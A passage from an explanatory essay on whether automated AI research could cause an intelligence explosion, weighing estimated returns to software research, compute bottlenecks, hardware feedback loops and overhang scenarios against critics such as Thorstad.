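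In one such trial, a reader added up the paper's separate guesses about gains beyond the brain and got fourteen factors of ten, where the paper had said twelve and then used ten. Davidson reran the simulation with sixteen. The chance of three years' progress in a year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years' progress in a year rose by about ten percentage points. So the critics are right that the extreme outcomes are sensitive to guesses about the limit. The three-year figure is less sensitive to them, but it depends almost entirely on the guess about the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that guess is the opinions of a few researchers.

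Another objection concerns training data, which Davidson and Houlden count as part of software. A reader pointed out that much recent progress came from using up the text on the internet, a gain that AI researchers can't repeat, however many there are. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. He expected AI researchers to produce data themselves, for instance by building practice environments, and thought that data aimed at particular skills might teach those skills better than the internet does. That is plausible for programming, where a computer can check the result, but it adds another quantity that nobody has measured.

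### Ten times faster in seventeen months

A shorter calculation appeared in September 2026, in a 22-author paper led by Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI and Sören Mindermann of the University of Cambridge. Their co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Davidson and Daniel Eth are also co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work.

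The paper claims only that preliminary evidence suggests automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and that this is likely enough to prepare for. The worked example in its supplement shows what current estimates would imply if nothing else slowed progress. Across three fields of AI research, lambda averages 1.40 and beta averages 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

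Software quality has to double about 8.5 times (log₂(10)/0.39) for progress to become ten times as fast. The paper assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it recently has for software that makes training more efficient. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

By the same arithmetic, the next nine doublings would take only another six weeks and make progress a hundred times as fast. The curve reaches infinity, where the equation fails, about 19 months after the start. Chan and colleagues stress that real constraints rule this out, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They add that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

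A lambda of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that researchers get in each other's way and use 0.6. If lambda were 0.6 and *r* stayed the same, beta would be 0.43, and progress would need about twenty doublings and three years to become ten times as fast. So even people who agree on *r* can disagree by a factor of two about how long the acceleration takes. They may also disagree about *r*, since the 90% range extends below 1 for two of the three fields.

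The example is cautious in assuming that progress starts at today's pace, because automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model used roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, the AI workforce would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million given the uncertainty, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

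### Agreement with the smooth exponential

The accelerating view has mostly the same structure as the gradual one. In both, capability is software quality times hardware, AI's share of the research rises continuously, and the moment when an AI first works on its own code has no special importance. In both views, AI can also reach parity with human researchers without a dramatic change in the pace of progress.

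The smooth-exponential and accelerating views differ on the exponents. Smooth exponential progress requires lambda to equal beta, or to be below beta if hardware keeps growing. Accelerating progress on fixed hardware requires lambda, after any discount for scarce experiments, to stay above beta for a substantial number of doublings.

The gap between the two views depends on which accelerating forecast is used. Ten doublings on fixed hardware make software about a thousand times as good. After those doublings, the pace of progress is unchanged in the smooth exponential, 1.3 times as fast as at the start in Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, and 15 times as fast with the exponents in Chan and colleagues' example. It would be a thousand times as fast if each doubling took half as long as the last, roughly as in Christiano's projection for the economy. The median simulation is therefore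 much closer to a smooth exponential than to Christiano's curve, apart from its initial eightfold speed-up.

The later calculations also don't support Christiano's prediction about the wider economy, because they concern research inside an AI company. Such a company could automate its own work before AI has transformed most other industries. Its software might then improve smoothly enough for the company to track the progress month by month, while world output still grows at its usual rate.

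## Whether better software brings the next improvement sooner

On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of research effort, is above 1, and fades if *r* is below 1. People can estimate *r* before AI takes over any research, because human researchers have been improving AI software for years.

Eth and Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take the growing team two months, three months, and four and a half months. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take two months, one and a half months, and a little over one month, and the efficiency curve reaches infinity after eight months. Research gets harder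 in both cases, but it gets harder faster than the team grows only in the first, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.63. The second corresponds to an *r* of 1.7.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate *r* needs only two growth rates. When both grow steadily, software quality grows *r* times as fast as research effort, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software quality}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

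Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. They apply it to the American economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 0.27. If AI software research had the same *r*, each doubling of software quality would take about thirteen times as much work as the one before.

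Eth and Davidson's calculation for algorithms in general gives a very different answer. On problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year. They estimate research effort from American figures for 1970 to 2014, when the number of programming jobs rose about 12-fold, master's degrees in computer science 20-fold and bachelor's degrees 25-fold. At 28% a year, efficiency doubles 15.7 times in those 44 years. A 12-fold rise in jobs is 3.6 doublings, so *r* is 15.7 divided by 3.6, or about 4.4. Using master's or bachelor's degrees instead gives 3.6 or 3.4, respectively. Eth and Davidson round the growth in effort to 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4, but they warn readers not to rely on that value.

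The 28% is also sensitive to which families are in the sample. Close to half of them hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. The median ranks just above the families that hardly improved, so a few more of those in the sample would have brought *r* close to zero.

### Estimates by field

For software, Erdil and colleagues go beyond the naive method and fit the equation to records of progress, allowing for random fluctuations. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved in small steps after 2013 but jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues convert gains in its Elo rating into efficiency by working out how much faster a computer would have to be to produce the same gain. Doubling the computer's speed adds about 99 points, so they count a 99-point gain from better software as one doubling of software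 quality.

The table shows Erdil and colleagues' central estimates, with the software figures as Eth and Davidson report them. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under linear constraints.

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| American productivity | 0.25 |
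| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the field most relevant to the most advanced AI among these, and its range for *r* includes values well below 1. They add that a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI suggested *r* is at least as high for language models. But the vision figure measures how efficiently researchers can train a system, whereas the feedback in the model depends on how much work the system does once it is running.

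Eth and Davidson use their judgement to adjust these figures into a forecast. Developers also improve an AI after its main training, for instance by fine-tuning it for particular tasks, and find ways to make it think faster. These gains multiply the gains in training efficiency, and counting them might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again. That puts *r* at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which researchers on fixed hardware would lack. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least fairly likely on fixed hardware, but that nobody can be confident either way.

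These adjustments matter more than the measurements because each can change *r* by about a factor of two, and lowering *r* for computer vision by a factor of 1.4 is enough to bring it down to the threshold.

An *r* below 1 also doesn't guarantee a slow start. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and software quality doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the first five still fit into ten months and make the software about 30 times as good. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into less than three months.

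Since *r* must fall as software nears its limits, Eth and Davidson infer that an explosion is more likely if AI automates research soon, while *r* is still high.

### How fast AI software improves

The numerator of *r* is uncertain. According to Eth and Davidson, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Training efficiency therefore rose about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The cost of running a model of a given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, a tenfold drop each year, but part of this comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months, or a fourfold gain in efficiency each year, for both training and running. Other estimates of the yearly gain for language models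 are about 6-fold and 16-fold to 60-fold.

Growth rates estimated from short periods of data can be even more extreme. For a while, the efficiency of training AI to play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days, which if sustained would be about a 25,000-fold increase in a year.

The next table shows how *r* changes with these estimates. It assumes that the research workforce doubles each year and that computing power for experiments quadruples, roughly the pace of the mid-2020s. The second column treats researchers as the only input. The third gives researchers and computing power equal weight, so effort doubles 1.5 times a year. The last column uses the same weights but holds computing power constant, so doubling the AI workforce raises effort by only half a doubling, which halves *r*.

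| Software gain per year | *r*, researchers only | *r*, researchers and computing power | *r* on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 16 times | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 60 times | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, *r* on fixed hardware exceeds 1 if software improves more than eightfold a year. The estimates of 3, 4 and 6 times a year therefore favour a gradual takeoff, and the higher estimates favour an explosion.

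However, researchers may not be able to sustain the pace that the highest figures describe. Once a large model can do something, developers can train a much smaller one on its answers. This raises software quality because the laboratory can run more copies on the same chips, but developers have to build the better large model first. The formula also assumes steady growth. A burst of progress after a single discovery raises the numerator for a year or two, even if later research is no more productive than before.

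### Why the record leaves so much open

Research effort and its results have usually grown together, so it is hard to tell how much each exponent contributes. In the American productivity data, the correlation between the two is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data only as informative about lambda and beta separately as roughly three independent observations. Their best estimates are 1.33 for lambda (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 for beta (standard error 2.51). They can estimate the ratio of lambda to beta much more precisely, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that extra research speeds up progress at all.

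That proviso matters because the same data can't rule out a lambda of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues say that anyone who believes it had an effect must have other reasons. Most people do, but it is hard to learn much from a long record in which everything rises steadily. This difficulty helps explain why Chan and colleagues can use a lambda of 1.40 and Davidson and Houlden one of 0.6, even though they start from much the same evidence on *r*.

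Estimates of *r* also depend on how research effort is measured. Someone studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the best ones, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and this makes *r* look lower. Suppose language models become four times as efficient each year. If the number of people working on them doubles each year, *r* is 2. If the ideas instead come from a wider research community that grows by 25% a year, *r* is about 6. A headcount also leaves out computing power and changes in the ability of the average researcher.

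The estimate of *r* also depends on how researchers measure software progress. OpenAI tracked how much computing power it took to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI instead used a statistical model that predicts a system's performance from its resources, and found a doubling time of 9 months between 2012 and 2022. If research effort grew equally fast in both periods, using OpenAI's figure would lower *r* for computer vision from 1.4 to 0.8.

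Some of this difference may come from improvements that pay off only at large scale. Erdil and colleagues point out that a new method can save a larger share of the computing power in a big application than in a small one, and measuring against a low fixed standard misses that extra saving. Eth and Davidson conclude that this could make an explosion less likely. As hardware grew, researchers could look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried. On fixed hardware they would run out of new scales, so returns might diminish faster than in the past.

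For most of the software fields, Erdil and colleagues also had so little data that they used Bayesian methods, which combine the evidence with prior assumptions about which values are plausible. Their estimates can change substantially depending on which of two similar ways they use to model random fluctuations. More advanced statistics can describe this uncertainty better than the naive method, but can't replace the missing data.

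### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He considers it an extraordinary claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks it needs extraordinary evidence. A period of rapid growth is not enough evidence, because such periods often end. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed down.

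Thorstad finds the same weakness in Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggests that the difference in their abilities was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such machines, so the example is about a particular skill rather than intelligence.

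Thorstad's point about extrapolation also applies to measured values of *r*. In OpenAI's data, image recognition systems became 44 times as efficient to train in seven years, which is about five and a half doublings. The first AI to automate research would need ten doublings to become a thousand times as good, and it would start from software more advanced than any in the record.

His evidence that returns diminish comes from many fields. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and only enormous increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. The semiconductor figure comes from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, who treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity.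 They find in many settings that the number of researchers is rising while their productivity is falling sharply.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, dispute this interpretation. They agree that research effort has risen considerably relative to productivity growth in agriculture and most other sectors, but deny that this is evidence that researchers have become less productive. They also doubt that such models can show with confidence that ideas are becoming harder to find.

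A better reply to Thorstad is that, even if his figures are right, falling research productivity doesn't imply that *r* is below 1. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort increased 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings, so *r* was about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips that AI uses, though they think these may be somewhat too high.

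Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of improvement. That is true, but the AI workforce also compounds. With an *r* of 5, each doubling of software quality takes about 15% more work than the last. After twenty doublings, the work per doubling has risen 16-fold, while the workforce has grown a millionfold. With the *r* of 0.27 from American productivity data, the work would rise 13-fold at every doubling and soon outgrow the workforce. Both sides therefore accept diminishing returns but disagree about how steep they are for AI software.

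Thorstad also objects that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time is eliminated, the program runs only ten times as fast. The growth rates behind *r* can't show whether AI will find ways around the slow steps in research.

Thorstad's last objection is that performance grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The model doesn't depend on such a rise in intelligence, because it measures only the quantity of work. But if an AI's contribution to research depended on something like its chess rating instead of how much work it did,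 the feedback would be far weaker.

### What diminishing returns do to the curve

In a toy model, an AI's intelligence *I* is a function of *Q*, all the research done so far, so $I = f(Q)$. On fixed hardware, the AI does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, so $dQ/dt = I$. If $f(Q) = Q^a$, each doubling of past research doubles intelligence *a* times. The exponent *a* is therefore the same as *r*, with a lambda of 1.

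In every row of the table, intelligence starts at 1. The rows differ only in how much intelligence the AI gains from its research.

| Intelligence as a function of past research | At time 10 | At time 100 | At time 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 3.3 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Cube root (*a* = 1/3) | 2.8 | 8.2 | 26 |
| Square root (*a* = 1/2) | 6 | 51 | 501 |
| *a* = 2/3 | 19 | about 1,200 | about 112,000 |
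| Proportional (*a* = 1) | about 22,000 | about 10⁴³ | about 10⁴³⁴ |
| *a* = 3/2 | infinite at time 2 | | |

With a square root, every gain in intelligence speeds up the AI's research, but intelligence still rises at a constant rate. With a power of two-thirds, it rises roughly as the square of time. The logarithmic row corresponds to the worry about chess ratings. Intelligence there is still below 17 after a million units of time and takes about 370 billion units to reach 30.

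Whether progress accelerates also depends on which quantity one plots. In the square-root row, intelligence rises linearly with time, but the total amount of research rises as the square of time. If an AI's power depends mainly on what it has already discovered, its power accelerates even though its intelligence doesn't.

Many software improvements save a fixed percentage of computing power, however efficient the program already is. This weakens the argument that, since nearly every field has diminishing returns, exponential growth is very unlikely and an explosion even more so. The proportional row, where growth is exponential, looks like a world without diminishing returns because each unit of research adds the same amount of intelligence. But the argument assumes that each discovery adds a fixed amount of intelligence, which these improvements don't do.

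Suppose every discovery makes the AI 10% better. Progress then accelerates despite diminishing returns, as long as each discovery takes less than 10% more research than the one before.

### Measuring returns by experiment

Better records of past progress would help. Eth and Davidson want AI companies to measure their software progress continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders. But causes that have always grown together are hard to separate without an experiment that varies them one at a time.

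To estimate lambda, a laboratory could give teams of different sizes the same software to improve, with the same computing power. If a team four times as large improves it twice as fast, lambda is 0.5. To estimate beta, the laboratory could give equally able teams versions of the software from different years. If a version ten times as efficient improves only half as fast, beta is 0.3, and *r* is about 1.7. The second experiment is difficult because people working today already know how their predecessors improved the older version, and so does any AI that has read the literature.

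Experiments could also separate researchers' contribution from that of their computers. A laboratory could assign computing budgets to its researchers at random and see how much those with small budgets still discovered. It could also train models with old methods on new data, and with new methods on old data, to measure how much of the apparent improvement in software comes from better data. This would matter for *r* because better data may be harder to produce on demand than better algorithms.

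Another test would be to develop new methods on small models and see whether they keep their advantage on larger ones. If they do, researchers with fixed hardware could learn a lot from small experiments. Encouragingly, Eth and Davidson report that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting whether a new method will still be better there. Testing that at the largest scale requires a full-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

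## Whether hardware holds software research back or allows a jump

Researchers have to test most new training methods to see whether they work, and every test uses computing power. A laboratory that replaces a thousand researchers with a million AI systems still has the same chips for experiments, so many of those systems may have to wait for computing time. In that case hardware holds back a software explosion. But AI can also help design and make chips, which adds a second feedback loop. If a laboratory already owns far more chips than it needs when its software becomes good enough to do research, the spare hardware could make takeoff sudden.

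### What extra researchers can do without extra chips

How far extra researchers can replace computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, usually written sigma (σ). Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to salaries. Sigma is 2 if laboratories respond by using about 20% more computing per researcher, and 0.5 if they use about 5% more.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that sigma is exactly 1. The general formula, with equal weights for AI labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*, gives a research effort of

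$$E=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When sigma is 0.5, this simplifies to 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*). If both inputs start at 1, effort also starts at 1. If labour then grows while *C* stays fixed, 1/*L* shrinks towards zero and effort approaches 2 without reaching it. At any sigma below 1, the exponent on labour is negative, so the labour term vanishes as labour grows, and effort can't rise above $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times its starting level.

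| Sigma | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

If beta is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so growth slows once research effort stops rising. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that if sigma is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires a negative beta, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant team of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. If sigma is above 1, an explosion only requires lambda to exceed beta.

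Acceleration can end long before research effort reaches its limit. With Davidson and Houlden's central values for lambda and beta, progress accelerates only while 1% more AI labour adds at least 0.42% to research effort. This figure starts at 0.5% and falls below 0.42% once software has improved about fourfold if sigma is 0.8, or about twentyfold if sigma is 0.9. So a sigma slightly below 1 still allows a short burst of accelerating progress.

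### Opposite estimates from the same companies

To estimate sigma, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies had responded to changing prices. A company that wants to keep its costs down uses more of whatever has become cheaper, and sigma is the strength of that response:

$$\ln\frac{\text{research computing}}{\text{staff}}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of computing}}+\text{constant}$$

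The estimate uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and computing prices from the cost of renting the chips each company probably used. The resulting sigma was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

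The paper also estimates a version of its model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments the company can run, rather than its total research computing. If the newest model takes a hundred times as much computing to train as the last one, a laboratory with a hundred times the computing can run no more full-sized tests than before. The estimate of sigma in this version was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sigma of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

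Both estimates reflect the same shift in company spending from wages to computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and when buyers spend a larger share of their money on something that has become cheaper, they are substituting it for the alternative. But models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became *more* expensive relative to wages. If the price of an experiment is used instead, the spending shifted towards something that had become more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without it.

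Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt each version. They have better data for the first, but if that version were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

The weakest figures are those for research computing, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio for every company and year from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. An error in this ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio was also constant. But a constant ratio implies that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts the size of training runs on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's close fit to the data isn't evidence for it. Epoch AI estimates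 that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

Most of their checks left the two results far apart. But in one, where they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, which means extra labour eventually stops helping. With equal weights, the limit would be about 270 times the starting effort, so it might not matter for a long time.

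In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Asking about doublings might not reveal much, though, because in the formula above, twice the labour raises effort by 33% if sigma is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, a gap that a manager's guess could easily miss. With a hundred times the labour, effort doubles in the first case and rises 35-fold in the second.

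### Getting more experiments from the same chips

Davidson's main reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025) that algorithms twice as efficient allow twice as many experiments on the same hardware. If so, labour and experiments both grow in proportion to software quality, and fixed hardware does not limit research effort even if sigma is zero.

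Whitfill and Wu had considered this. More efficient algorithms improve a laboratory's experiments and its largest training runs by the same factor, so in their second version the number of full-sized experiments stays the same. Which side is right depends on what makes an experiment informative. Better software reduces the computing each test needs if researchers can learn what they need by training a model to a fixed level of ability, but not if each test has to use as much computing as the next big model will.

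Small experiments also help, because if tests that use a thousandth of the computing are reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A fixed gain like this doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. But AI researchers might learn to predict results from smaller and smaller tests, or to choose experiments well enough to need fewer, and then the same chips would yield more and more useful experiments. Nobody has measured whether AI is improving at these skills faster than research is getting harder.

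Davidson and colleagues also cite economic research that found software and labour to be substitutes. This is weaker support because the dispute here is about whether researchers can replace experiments, not whether software can replace workers.

AI researchers need chips to run, just as experiments do. A laboratory with more AI researchers than it can use could switch some off and use their chips for experiments, but the gain is limited. If experiments already take half its chips, the laboratory can at most double the computing available for them.

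### When AI improves the chips too

Models of a software explosion usually hold hardware fixed. Ord explains that this is a reasonable simplification if hardware grows much more slowly than software. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek let hardware change. In their model, AI labour equals software quality times the number of chips times the quality of each chip, measured by how many calculations it can do. AI can take over tasks in software research, chip research, other research, and the production of goods and services. Higher production pays for more chips.

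Suppose AI labour rises by 1%, and that AI does a fraction $f_S$ of the tasks in software research. Research effort there rises by $f_S$%, and software eventually improves by $f_S r_S$%, where $r_S$ is the returns to software research. Chip quality likewise improves by $f_Q r_Q$%. The economy also produces more, which buys more chips. Since AI labour is a product, these percentages add up to the next rise in AI labour, and growth is explosive if they add up to more than 1%. In the 2025 version of the model, which treats capital as wearing out immediately to keep the algebra simple, the condition is

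$$f_S r_S + f_Q r_Q + f_Y + \frac{f_A r_A}{0.6} > 1$$

Here $f_Y$ is the fraction of ordinary production that AI does, $f_A$ is its fraction of research outside computing, and 0.6 is labour's share of income. With rough estimates of the returns, this becomes

$$f_S + 5f_Q + f_Y + 0.5f_A > 1$$

Automating all software research brings the sum exactly to the threshold. Automating a fifth of chip research and nothing else also brings it there, because past returns to chip research were so high. If AI does all the software research and 5% of everything else, the sum is about 1.33, and chip research accounts for most of the excess over the threshold.

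*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates that combination using trends in AI progress, and its model economy reaches infinity within six years. So a laboratory whose software loop is slightly too weak to explode by itself could still be part of an explosion if AI also does a little of the work in the rest of the economy.

Tractors produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people could invent better tractors, yet the automation of farming didn't lead to infinite growth. One answer is that perhaps it did put the world on that path, since the condition shows whether growth is heading for an explosion, not when it would happen. Another is that returns diminish less steeply in computing than in most other fields.

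Their formula also assumes that one input can always replace another, which is what the dispute over sigma is about. The 2026 paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, list shortages of computing power first among the evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50% for software improvements, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for greater chip production. The loops with better odds are also slower. These estimates are judgements based on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, so they don't provide independent support for the model.

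If sigma is low, computing power limits research effort, so effort can't outgrow computing power for long, and software quality settles at a growth rate *r* times that of hardware. Software then can't explode by itself, but anything that makes the supply of chips grow faster, including the chip loops, makes software quality grow faster too.

### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists if, when the software for an AI is finally written, there is already much more idle or cheap computing power than the AI needs. *Why early singularities are softer* explains how this could make a takeoff sudden. If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, so the intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the hardware supply. If software holds AI back, chips will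 keep improving for years after they are good enough to run such an AI. The laboratory that finally writes the software can then run many copies of it, or a very fast one, immediately.

In Sandberg and Shulman's example, processors as powerful as a human brain become cheap by 2040. If chips double in power every two years, the money that buys hardware for one human-level AI in 2040 would buy enough for 32 in 2050 and about 33,000 in 2070. They conclude that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early takeoff that starts gradually, and that pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. They find it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

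An overhang also avoids the shortage of experiments, because the spare chips can run both experiments and AI researchers. If both inputs grow 33,000-fold, research effort does too, whatever the value of sigma.

But the argument has a weakness in its reason for expecting software to be late. Hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Sandberg and Shulman suggest that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten years. But if research is so hard to divide among people, it is also hard to divide among copies of an AI. With a lambda of 0.6, 33,000 times the effort makes progress about 500 times as fast, but only about 13 times as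 fast with a lambda of 0.25. Running the AI faster instead of copying it would avoid some of this loss, but wouldn't shorten the experiments.

An overhang, in which hardware piles up unused, is also impossible if capability is simply *S* × *H* and software improves smoothly. Software a thousand times worse than human level does as much research as human-level software if it runs on a thousand times as many chips. Developers with plenty of hardware would therefore use poor software for research early, and AI's share of the research would rise gradually. An overhang requires that software below some standard be nearly worthless for research, however many chips run it.

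### Computing power in 2026

Today's hardware supply looks more like Sandberg and Shulman's early case. The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and AI companies pay for their chips largely with investors' money because their revenue doesn't cover the cost. They are buying hardware to run software they already have, rather than holding spare hardware until software can use it.

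But an early takeoff need not be as soft as it looked in 2010. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, capacity grows a thousandfold in under six years, compared with twenty years if it doubled every two years. An overhang would also build up faster. If the last ability needed for research arrived five years late, capacity would grow about 390-fold in the meantime, compared with less than sixfold at the slower rate.

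Sandberg and Shulman's early case also assumes that the first human-level AI leaves little computing for extra copies. Current AI doesn't fit that assumption, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million AI workers for OpenAI. That many would give a company with 5,000 researchers 4,000 times as much labour, on existing chips, as soon as the AI was good enough. The company wouldn't gain any chips for experiments, so the effect on research depends on sigma. Research effort would roughly double if sigma is 0.5, and rise about 60-fold if it is 1.

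AI probably won't take over all this work at once. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth is gradual but very steep, and it means the switch from human to AI labour is already under way in coding, the part of research that AI does best. Outsiders can partly observe this switch.

The supply of computing also cannot keep growing 3.3-fold a year indefinitely. Chips are becoming more efficient, but even if the calculations they perform per unit of electricity doubled every two years, AI's electricity use would still have to grow 2.3-fold a year, or almost 70-fold in five years. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. Spending on computing also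 cannot grow much faster than the world economy forever, and investors could lose confidence and cut off funds well before it reaches that limit.

If training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year while total capacity grows 3.3-fold, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips will grow by 20% to 50% each year. Researchers could no longer run as many full-sized experiments as before. This would test Whitfill and Wu's second version, because software progress should slow down if such experiments are what limits research.

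A shortage of training hardware could even create an overhang in the opposite direction, with software waiting for chips. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues report, have algorithms for the main stage of training improving 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, ability is

$$\text{ability}=\min(A,T)\times T$$

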